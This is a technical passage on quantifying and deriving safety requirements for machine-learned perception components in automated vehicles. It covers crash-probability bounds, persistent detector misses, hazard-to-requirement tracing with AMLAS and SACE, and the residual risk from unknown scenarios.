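**P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55**

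C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 55 frames contain a miss. For p, Salay and colleagues used the measured miss rate plus an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence:

| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
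| Upper bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Multiplying by the exposure of 0.0022 gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per driving hour, or one crash in roughly 125 hours.

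This is an upper bound for a single pattern. A full safety case needs a similar calculation for every other pattern and a residual term for patterns that nobody listed.

### What the bound tells an engineer

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but contribute 89% of the bound, because Salay and colleagues had only 67 crowded frames. The detector missed the car ahead in three of them, and with so few frames the allowance for sampling error is larger than the miss rate itself. The measured miss rate was lower in crowds (4.5%) than elsewhere (5.2%), so the 89% is not evidence that the detector performs worse in crowds and should be retrained on more crowded scenes.

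The better response is to test a larger number of crowded frames. If the team tested about 1,270 of them and found the same miss rate of 4.5%, the allowance would shrink to 0.015 and the upper bound on the miss rate would fall from 0.110 to 0.060. The total bound would then fall to 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, about a ninth of its previous value, with no change to the detector. Nominal scenes would account for nearly all of the remaining bound, so testing additional crowded frames would barely reduce it.

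The bound is this sensitive because the pattern requires many misses. Raising the nominal miss rate from 0.052 to 0.067 makes 14 or more misses about 19 times as likely. The same formula gives about 6 crashes in 10 million approaches if it uses the measured miss rates with no allowance for sampling error. The published bound is roughly 170 times higher.

Salay and colleagues calculated the allowance with a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames. However, the approximation is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level raises the upper bound for crowded scenes from 0.110 to about 0.154, which makes the total bound about 16 times as high. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, used exact intervals and warned that approximate ones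 need extra care to remain conservative.

ISCaP also makes updating the safety case less work. If the team retrains the detector, it has to measure the miss rates again, but the scenario, the 14-miss pattern and the exposure usually stay the same. If the team changes the brakes or the tracker, it has to derive the pattern again, even though the detector is the same.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) later reused the stopped-car case for YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, on a dataset that includes night and snow. It left out the step from frames to sequences and obtained a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, over 2,000 times the result for PointPillars and equivalent to about 18 crashes per driving hour.

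Salvi and colleagues describe the 14-miss condition, but they enter the rate of single missed frames, 0.23, where the template requires the probability of the pattern. Their calculation treats one missed frame as a crash, which isn't cautious at such a high miss rate. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 23% of frames would miss 14 or more out of 55 in about 40% of approaches, which is higher than the 23% they used.

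### When misses persist

The binomial formula assumes that misses are independent, and its result depends heavily on this being true. Salay and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. A detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame.

Suppose that one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind the detector always misses, such as a car with an odd trailer or a very dark finish. Every approach to such a car contains the error pattern, so these cars add 1 in 10,000, or 10 × 10⁻⁵, to the probability per approach. This is slightly more than the whole published bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. If one car in 1,000 were of this kind, the addition would be about ten times the bound.

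The frame test would probably not reveal the problem. If one car in 10,000 is invisible, the average miss rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, and a test of 1,546 frames would probably not include such a car.

In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give direct evidence that misses persist. They studied lidar and camera detectors on KITTI, the dataset used for the stopped-car case, and state that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated. In one example, a detector detects a car for some time, misses it for three frames and then detects it again. They attribute the misses to the car's distance and to black surfaces, which absorb the laser light, and both causes last longer than a tenth of a second.

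This also affects how a tracker should work. Suppose a tracker gives a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and treats the detector's misses as independent, each with a 5% chance. Three misses in a row lower that probability to 11%, because they would be so unlikely if the car were real. Motro and Ghosh instead include the possibility that the car is temporarily undetectable, and the probability falls only to 87.5%. Tracking improved notably for all three detectors they tried.

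In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested another lidar detector, CenterPoint, on street scenes. In 15% of the test frames, it missed at least one road user in the area up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. They trained a program to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity over the previous 1.5 seconds. The program predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it recognised them in the current frame, scoring 0.687 and 0.692 respectively, where guessing scores 0.5.

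Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible reason for this. But the result is only indirect evidence, because their labels record whether the detector missed anyone in a frame, not whether it missed the same road user each time.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't assume that errors are independent when they argue that a system is safe. In their example, a vehicle drives towards a stationary object and brakes as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold. It crashes only if every estimate is too long. The probability that all the estimates are too long can't exceed the probability that any particular one is, so the smallest of these individual probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of a crash, however strongly the errors are related.

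If that smallest probability is below 0.001 and there is less than one object per 100 km, the vehicle has less than one collision per 100,000 km. To argue that a system is unsafe, the team instead assumes independence, which favours the system. If the system still misses its safety target, the team can reject it.

The cautious bound from Vaicenavicius and colleagues requires more data but is still practical. To show with 90% confidence that there is less than one collision per million kilometres, a team could show that the probability of a bad estimate and the number of objects per kilometre are both below 0.001. If both true values are 0.0005, about 16,000 sampled frames and 26,500 km of observed road give the team an 80% chance of establishing each bound. Vaicenavicius and colleagues stress that their example is highly simplified, and it treats needless braking as harmless.

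The stopped-car calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect. If misses were independent, they would be scattered across the approach, and the tracker would bridge almost all of them. Even at the crowded-scene bound of 0.110, nine misses in a row would occur in only about one approach in ten million. The formula therefore counts many approaches with scattered misses that the vehicle would survive but leaves out the persistent misses that are most likely to cause a crash, and these two errors may not cancel out.

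One way to correct this is to use a separate formula for each condition, which ISCaP allows. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors caused by rain could count as independent, but not errors caused by a car's reflective surface. They plan separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

For unusual cars, the team needs to know what share of stopped cars the detector misses for most of an approach, so it has to count whole approaches instead of frames. If the detector missed no car this way in about 30,000 independent approaches, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of such a miss is below 1 in 10,000.

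### Working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour

Salay and colleagues worked out the 14-miss pattern for one scenario but left a general method for finding such patterns to future work. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who both worked on ISCaP, supplied a method with their error model, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), which adds time and magnitude to ISO 21448's chain of causes. Hazardous behaviour patterns specify how far and for how long a vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to be dangerous, and hazardous error patterns specify the same for a component's output.

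STEAM also covers components whose output has no single correct value. For example, if another car might plausibly turn, a prediction component makes an error by ruling out the turn, even if the car then drives straight on.

The accompanying method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), starts with a simple model of the vehicle, the road and the intended driving behaviour. The analyst first checks that the intended behaviour is safe, then adds deviations and calculates their consequences. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example again involves a stopped car, but here the approaching vehicle travels at 15 m/s, normally brakes at 1 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

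The damage depends on how many interruptions there are, when they begin and how long they last. In one example, interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds together lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a faster impact, so the analyst only has to find the worst single one. They calculated the shortest interruption that could lead to each of the car industry's severity classes, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries):

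| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 s |
| S3 | Over 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s |

This vehicle can survive an interruption about four times as long as the 0.48 seconds in the earlier case, even though it travels faster, in large part because its emergency brakes are much stronger. A team can therefore sometimes make a detector's errors less dangerous without improving the detector.

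Next, the analyst works backwards through the components. For each one, they look for the set of all input sequences that would cause the dangerous output, called the weakest precondition, a term from program verification. This set is easy to find for the planner, which fails to brake exactly when the tracker reports no car, so 19 or more steps without braking (at ten steps a second) correspond to 19 or more steps without a tracked car.

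The tracker is harder to analyze, since many combinations of misses could make it lose the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use a larger set that is simpler to define: all sequences in which the detector misses the car at least 19 times. The tracker can hide the detector's misses but never adds any, so this set includes every dangerous sequence, along with some harmless ones. The analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can list every image that would make a neural network miss a car. The team then has to test the detector to estimate how often the pattern occurs.

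The results form a fault tree in which each node is a pattern over time instead of a single failure. The tree can also include combinations of errors, which an ordinary deviation table usually leaves out. For example, the vehicle may brake too weakly because it underestimates its own speed, and also miss the stopped car in some frames. The analyst decides how large a speed error to tolerate, then calculates how many misses are safe with that error present. If errors beyond each limit are rare and independent of each other, the analyst can ignore the chance that they occur together. It is reasonable to assume independence for a wheel sensor and a lidar, but not for two cameras in the same fog.

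### How well the method predicted a real system

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared MoSAFE's prediction with WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system that runs on a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. They adjusted the model to match the car's braking, acceleration and delays. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses should be safe, because the car could tolerate 7 missed frames and the tracker could bridge another 9.

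They then ran the real software in a detailed simulator and removed the stopped car from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, starting at the moment the model predicted would be most dangerous. They repeated each test 100 times. Removing the car for 23 frames caused no collisions, removing it for 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and removing it for 27 caused a collision in every run.

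The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumed full acceleration during the interruption and the real software accelerated more gently. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search without the model would probably have needed orders of magnitude more runs.

Based on these tests, they propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, rather than 17 or more, the threshold the model alone would give. This weakens the guarantee, because the model covers every sequence of up to 16 misses, while the higher threshold relies partly on simulations of one kind of gap. A hundred runs without a crash are also consistent with a crash probability of up to about 3%.

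If misses are independent, the choice of limit greatly affects the calculated risk. At a miss rate of 0.067, 24 or more misses in 56 frames are over two million times less likely than 17 or more. But if most dangerous misses come from cars that the detector misses in all 56 frames, raising the limit changes the real risk very little, because those cars exceed either limit. A team that adopts the higher limit should therefore estimate the probability of a dangerous sequence from data on whole approaches.

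Czarnecki and Kuwajima also disagree with ISO 21448's requirement that engineers identify triggering conditions. They argue that this may be impossible for a neural network, which may miss an object because of its surroundings or some pattern in the image that nobody can describe. They think it is enough to divide driving into conditions such as vehicle type and weather, and measure how often the error pattern occurs in each.

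This works only if the test data contain enough of the rare cases, since an average can hide the few cars that the detector always misses. If the team knows why the detector misses them, for example because black surfaces absorb laser light, it knows which cars to collect more data on.

The two researchers applied their approach to six driving scenarios, including a slower car merging in front and a failure to yield at a stop sign, but left steering errors to future work. The backward analysis also needs interfaces that people can interpret, such as a list of detected cars. In driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no clear meaning, so the analyst can't specify which values are errors. A team can still work out how long such a vehicle may fail to brake, but can't trace that limit back to a requirement for any one part of the network.

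## Turning hazards into requirements on the learned component

A hazard analysis of emergency braking produces constraints such as "the vehicle must brake in time for any person in its path". A developer cannot train or test a network directly on that sentence, because training requires labelled images and a measure of error, and testing requires a pass threshold. The stopped-car calculation helps by expressing a crash as a number of missed frames. Engineers still have to decide how much of the vehicle's total risk the detector may account for, and which measurable properties would keep it within that share.

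### From the system to the component to the model

AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, covers turning hazards into requirements on the learned component in the first two of its six stages. In stage 1, safety engineers work out what the component must do from the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role. The resulting requirements contain no machine-learning terms and would apply equally to a hand-written program.

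In stage 2 of AMLAS, engineers and developers translate what the component must do into requirements on the model. For example, a component may have to identify pedestrians at a crossing "in their correct position" from 50 metres away. The requirement on the model could then be that the box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The requirements must always cover performance, which a metric can measure, and robustness, meaning that the model still performs well when inputs differ somewhat from its training data.

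Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through both stages for a detector of stop signs. They start with the number of signs that a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers also need to know how many detections the decision software requires, and how far from the sign the vehicle must start braking. The paper gives the resulting requirements without the calculation behind them:

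| Requirement on the component | Danger if the component violates it |
|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m | Vehicle enters a junction at speed |
| Report a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames | Vehicle stops needlessly and another hits it from behind |
| Place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position | Vehicle obeys a sign meant for other traffic |

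These numbers can be judged only together with the rest of the vehicle. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several detections before it brakes. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame and detects the others in every frame will still meet the 95% requirement, so they should check the percentage for each sign separately.

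For stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds), precision (the share of its detections that are real) and how closely its boxes match the true ones. A detector can reach this threshold while violating one of the original requirements. For example, one that finds 93% of the signs and never reports a false one could pass with a score of 0.93, although the first requirement is to find 95%. The AMLAS guidance warns that one measure is rarely enough. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, but keeping three separate thresholds would be simpler.

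The robustness requirement is that the model reaches the same score under varying conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, so a team can't collect many real images of each.

Some errors are also more serious than others. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. A requirement on overall accuracy weights both errors equally, so a developer needs a separate, stricter limit on how often the component reads a sign as a higher speed than it shows.

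To check that the model's requirements preserve the intent of the original ones, AMLAS suggests having experts review the model's requirements or simulating a system that satisfies them. A simulation is most informative if the detector only just meets the requirement and makes its permitted errors at the worst moments. Simulating a detector that misses every twentieth sign completely would quickly expose the problem with pooled frames.

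When the learned component controls the whole vehicle, the system's safety requirements may need no translation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to a small delivery vehicle that learns to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The stage 1 requirements pass to the developers unchanged. The team's HAZOP found that a cumulative total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones puts the goods at substantial risk, but the corresponding requirement only forbids being in an unsafe zone "for longer than 20 timesteps", without saying that the limit is cumulative. A vehicle that spent 15 steps in each of five zones would arguably comply, despite 75 steps of exposure.

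### Searching again at each level of the design

AMLAS takes the component's place in the system as given. Its companion, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the levels above and describes how to break down requirements from the whole system to its subsystems and parts. At each level, engineers derive requirements from the level above, design something that can meet them, and then search for hazardous failures that the new design could introduce. They repeat the search because a design can satisfy every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous.

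A team can identify some failures only after it has chosen specific parts. Suppose a passenger shuttle must keep its distance from the footpath, and the engineers decide to measure that distance with cameras. They may discover that these cameras work poorly in strong sunlight at a shallow angle to the road, so the shuttle could drive too close to people on the path. Nobody could have found this problem from the original requirement, because it didn't mention cameras.

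SACE recommends HAZOP while the design is still abstract and FMEA once the parts and their properties are known. It adds the guide word "erroneous but credible" for wrong information that no plausibility check would reject. If the team changes the design to deal with a failure, it has to search for failures again. For instance, an office robot that misses translucent walls may need another type of sensor, which will have its own weaknesses. When the decomposition reaches a learned component, SACE directs the team to AMLAS.

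ISO/PAS 8800 covers similar topics for road vehicles. It applies to undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. One clause covers deriving safety requirements for these elements, including managing uncertainty, defining the input space more precisely, restricting insufficient outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Another covers safety analysis, including analysis of test results, so the search for causes continues after developers have trained a model. ISO proposed a second part with general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but has listed the proposal as abandoned since 16 March 2026.

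Engineers have applied AMLAS to several systems, including the pedestrian braking system SMIRK. But neither AMLAS nor SACE gives detailed instructions for writing a requirement on a learned component, judging whether it is sufficient, or tracing it back to a hazard. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call this a significant gap and report few concrete solutions elsewhere in the literature for tracing requirements.

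### Dividing a risk target with a fault tree

Engineers can use a fault tree to find the missing number. They start with a tolerable probability for the hazard and divide it among the parts. They can also work in the other direction, combining the failure probabilities of the parts into the probability of the hazard.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe the downward route for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They begin with properties the mission must have, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment. They then use a HAZOP to identify deviations, including a wrong value from the object detector. A HAZOP table does not convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and consequences. The team therefore first writes out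 each path as a chain of events, from the misclassified object through the path planner to the loss of safe distance. Each chain becomes a branch of the tree, and logic gates show how the branches combine.

Their published tree has no probabilities, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to a pipeline in at most 1 in 10,000 missions:

| Cause | Share of the target, per mission |
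|---|---|
| Thrusters or control software fail | 2 in 100,000 |
| Vehicle misjudges its own position | 3 in 100,000 |
| Detector misclassifies the pipeline and acoustic guidance does not correct the error | 5 in 100,000 |

Any one of these causes is enough, so the shares add up to the target. The last cause requires two failures together. If the acoustic guidance fails to correct 1 error in 100, the detector can be allowed to misclassify a pipeline in 5 out of 1,000 missions. If engineers improve the guidance so that it misses only 1 error in 1,000, the allowed rate for the detector is ten times higher. Dong and colleagues recommend trying such alternatives until the team finds a combination it can build.

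The result depends on whether the two failures are independent. If clutter on the seabed confuses both the camera and the acoustic guidance, the guidance might fail in half the cases where the detector fails. The detector can then be allowed to fail in only 1 in 10,000 missions instead of 5 in 1,000, even though neither part has changed.

Someone also has to choose the top-level safety target. Dong and colleagues mention several principles for choosing it, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but note that statistics on how well those people perform may be lacking.

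At the bottom of the tree, they express the detector's target as the probability of misclassifying a random input, weighting inputs by how often they occur in operation. This measure treats successive inputs as independent, but consecutive images of the same pipeline are not independent. A requirement for a component that processes video must therefore also cover runs of errors.

### Keeping a car in its lane

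*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces one hazard from the vehicle to the model. In its example, a car 1.8 m wide drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7 m lane on a US highway. A learned detector finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

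The hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally. The chain of requirements runs as follows:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
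| Lane detector | Limits on position errors, false markings and missed markings, and fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a limit on the average position error |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. No team can test a car for that long before selling it, so teams need requirements they can check on a set of images.

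The 0.66 m comes from the safe drivable area. In the centre of the lane, the car has 0.95 m to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m for everything else, such as imprecise steering. The limit of 94 frames corresponds to 0.94 seconds, which implies 100 frames a second. An error may therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m.

Shahbeigi and colleagues contrast their requirements with a conventional one: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker. This would be adequate for a part that either works or doesn't, but a requirement on a learned component must also specify how accurate the positions must be, how often they may be wrong and for how long. Their template has fields for the operating context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which to assess the metric, the tolerable probability of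 failure and the confidence in the result. Such a template would have improved Imrie and colleagues' requirement on unsafe zones, because an engineer who has to fill in the number of inputs must decide whether the 20 steps are consecutive or cumulative.

The detector's requirements must also define what counts as an error. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a minimum length of 30 cm for a marking, so that debris and fragments of worn paint do not count as markings, and expect to adjust the length after tests.

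### Why a false marking close to the car is worse

The paper rates false markings closer to the car than the real one as more critical than those further away, because the closer ones may make the car drift or leave the road. It doesn't explain the difference, but the way a tracker finds the lane centre suggests a reason. Suppose the tracker takes the nearest line on each side as the lane boundary. With the car in the centre, each real marking is 1.85 m away. If the detector reports a crack in the road 0.7 m beyond the left marking, the tracker ignores it because the real marking is nearer. If the crack is 0.7 m inside the left marking, the tracker uses the crack instead, and the boundary appears to be only 1.15 m away.

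As long as the detector finds the right marking, the calculated centre moves by half of the 0.7 m error, or 0.35 m, which is within the 0.66 m limit. If the detector misses the right marking and the tracker assumes a lane width of 3.7 m, the centre moves by the full 0.7 m and exceeds the limit, even though each error is tolerable on its own.

The distant crack is harmless only while the detector finds the real marking. If it misses that marking, the tracker will use the crack, and the car will steer 0.35 m or 0.7 m too far to the left. A requirement that tolerates distant false markings therefore depends on a strict requirement on missed markings.

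### Recalculating the tolerable failure rate

To derive the model's accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues require that the probability of failure in 143 consecutive frames stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each frame fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

**p¹⁴³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.86**

A detector could be wrong in 86% of frames and still meet this limit, because 143 independent errors in a row are so unlikely. Such a detector would be unsafe in a car. The limit allows it only because it assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for a camera that films the same stretch of road 100 times a second.

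Shahbeigi and colleagues do not rely on that assumption here. They let the failure probability grow by 5% with each frame, to represent errors that tend to persist. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities gives:

**p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.027**

This reproduces the paper's figure of 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. However, the factors in the product should be probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and they start at 0.027, pass 1 at the 76th frame and reach about 27 by the last one. The factors above 1 inflate the product, so p has to be very small to compensate.

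If the failure probability stops growing at 1, the same model allows a failure rate of about 0.24. Starting from that rate, the probability reaches 1 after roughly 30 frames, and every later frame is certain to fail.

| Assumption about errors | Largest tolerable failure rate | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5% growth per frame, with no cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| 5% growth per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
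| A systematic fault | None | No accuracy is enough |

The paper's mistake makes its figure too cautious, but the corrected figure isn't reliable either, because it depends on a growth rate that the paper assumes and doesn't measure. The capped model allows a failure rate of 0.14 if growth is 10% per frame, but only 0.07 if growth is 20%.

The limits for the vehicle and for perception apply per hour, but the calculation covers a single run of 143 frames and doesn't convert between the two. At 100 frames a second, such a run could start at any of 360,000 points in an hour. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is an hourly limit, the limit for each starting point is 360,000 times smaller. This lowers the tolerable rate from 0.86 to 0.79 for independent errors and from 0.24 to 0.17 in the capped model, so omitting the conversion matters less than the choice of growth rate.

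A systematic fault invalidates all these figures. If a particular road surface always misleads the detector, the failure probability on that surface is 1 in every frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that developers must eliminate such faults. They add that if any failure during validation is reproducible, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team must go back through the safety process.

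### From the failure rate to recall and precision

The paper finally requires an accuracy of 0.889 rather than 0.973. This allows errors in 11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%, about four times as many. Shahbeigi and colleagues call 0.889 a practical lower bound and explain that they balanced the calculated value against protective measures in the system's architecture and the results of offline validation, but they don't show how much each contributes. The threshold is stricter than the 0.76 from the capped model, so it may well be adequate, but it is based on engineering judgement and no longer follows from the top-level figure of 10⁻⁸.

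The limits on recall and precision come from two other constraints. Errors may occur in at most 2.7% of frames, and the detector may output no marking in at most 79.8%. The second figure is the per-frame failure rate at which the probability that 94 independent frames in a row all fail is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first figure assumes that errors persist from frame to frame, so the derivation makes two incompatible assumptions about the same detector.

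The resulting thresholds also do not guarantee the 2.7%. Suppose a marking is visible in every frame, and the detector has a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. It then misses the marking in about 9% of frames and reports a false one in about 0.5%, for a total of 9.4%. This meets the accuracy threshold of 0.889 but is more than three times 2.7%. With these values of recall and precision, errors stay below 2.7% only if markings are present in less than about 29% of frames, which would be unusual on a highway.

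The paper also misstates the limit on position error. It requires the mean squared error of correct detections to be below 0.66 m, but squared error is measured in m². A limit of 0.66 m² would permit a constant error of 0.81 m, so the limit would have to be 0.44 m² to match the 0.66 m in the perception requirement. Even then, the average could stay below the limit despite a few long stretches with large errors. A limit on how long the error may exceed 0.66 m would address the hazard more directly.

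### How far to trust the numbers

The tolerable failure rate behind figures such as a recall of 0.910 varies from 0.027 to 0.86 depending on how errors persist, so the figures are less precise than their three digits suggest. Meeting the thresholds is therefore poor evidence that the car leaves its lane less than once in 100 million hours. If a repaired strip of road causes detector errors for 1.5 seconds on every pass, the car could meet such a strip only once in 1.7 billion hours of driving to stay within 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A test on single frames would probably not reveal the strip, as with the stopped cars that a detector always misses.

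Labelling errors also limit how accurately a team can measure these figures. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Lane markings are probably easier to judge, but a team that wants to confirm a precision of 0.995 needs to know that wrong labels affect far fewer than 1 in 200 detections.

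The thresholds are still useful for rejecting models. A detector with a recall of 0.7 on clear, dry roads has failed a requirement that everyone agreed on in advance, so the developers can't argue afterwards that 0.7 is good enough. Shahbeigi and colleagues also want the model to meet its requirements in each part of the operational design domain, such as sunshine and rain, and they add conditions until the parts cover everything relevant to the model. Checking each part separately reveals a failure in the rain even when the average performance is good.

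The links between the levels may be more useful than the final figures, because without a written record of them, someone would have to notice by chance that a limit needs to change. If the manufacturer wants to use the system in lanes 3.5 m wide, the car has 0.1 m less to spare on each side, and an engineer can see from the links that the 0.66 m limit has to shrink. If a new tracker can extrapolate safely for only half a second, the limit of 94 frames falls to 50.

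The 5% growth is the assumption in the chain that most needs evidence. A team can replace it with data by recording how long the detector's errors last on real drives, separately for each condition. It could then add a requirement on the errors themselves, for example that no run of consecutive errors in the test drives may exceed 50 frames, and investigate every run that comes close. Engineers could trace a long run to a particular stretch of road and a possible systematic fault, which they could not find from an accuracy figure.

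## Finding hazardous states that the analysts missed

Every requirement in the lane-keeping chain traces back to a hazard that an analyst listed, so a hazardous state missing from the list leads to no requirement. No method guarantees a complete list, but a team can estimate how much risk comes from unlisted states and search for those states before an accident exposes them.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios

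ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The area that matters for completeness contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, which engineers call "unknown unsafe". Koopman and Widen describe the standard's method as shrinking this area until no unreasonable risk remains.

Analysis alone cannot show that the area is small enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring engineers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low. One way is to drive for a long time in representative conditions and count hazardous events, whatever their cause. If none occurs in n hours, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n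 per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours, the team therefore needs about three million hours without an event.

The four areas represent the number of scenarios, not their risk, so discovering a thousand very rare scenarios may reduce the unknown risk less than discovering a single common one. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, for example to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

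A quantitative safety case needs a number for the unknown part. In their template for perception components, Salay and colleagues add it to the bounds for the listed error patterns:

**crash probability ≤ residual term + sum of the bounds for all listed patterns**

The residual term is an upper bound on the probability of a crash from any error pattern not on the list. A team that omits it in effect sets it to zero, and so claims that its list is complete.

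### Can records of human crashes supply the residual term?

Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. If a team analyses every scenario on the list that a misperception could cause, it could base the residual term on the other 0.6% of crashes. Salay and colleagues say this assumes that data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated vehicles, and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter.

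The 0.6% is a share of crashes, so the team has to multiply it by a crash rate. If it uses its own vehicle's calculated rate, halving the risk from missed stopped cars would also reduce the estimated risk of crashes that nobody has thought of, which makes no sense. The human crash rate is a better choice. If the vehicle has to be ten times as safe as human drivers, 0.6% of the human rate uses up 6% of its risk budget.

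The assumption about human crashes is harder to correct. Crash records contain few examples of situations that people handle easily, but a machine may fail in those situations. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) used statistical tests to find scenes that might contain an unknown triggering condition, then asked experts to explain them. The experts suggested, for example, cars loaded on a trailer, which would confuse few human drivers. Of the 62 scenes picked out by the test for missed objects, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 and could not explain the other 29. Some of those 29 may be chance results, but others may reflect weaknesses in the perception system that people cannot recognise by looking at the scene.

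A list of crash scenarios can also include a situation but omit the dangerous error a vehicle could make in it. A category for collisions with pedestrians would cover the San Francisco robotaxi's first impact with the woman, but it would not prompt an analyst to ask whether the vehicle might then pull over with her underneath. Dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus, does not appear in crash statistics.

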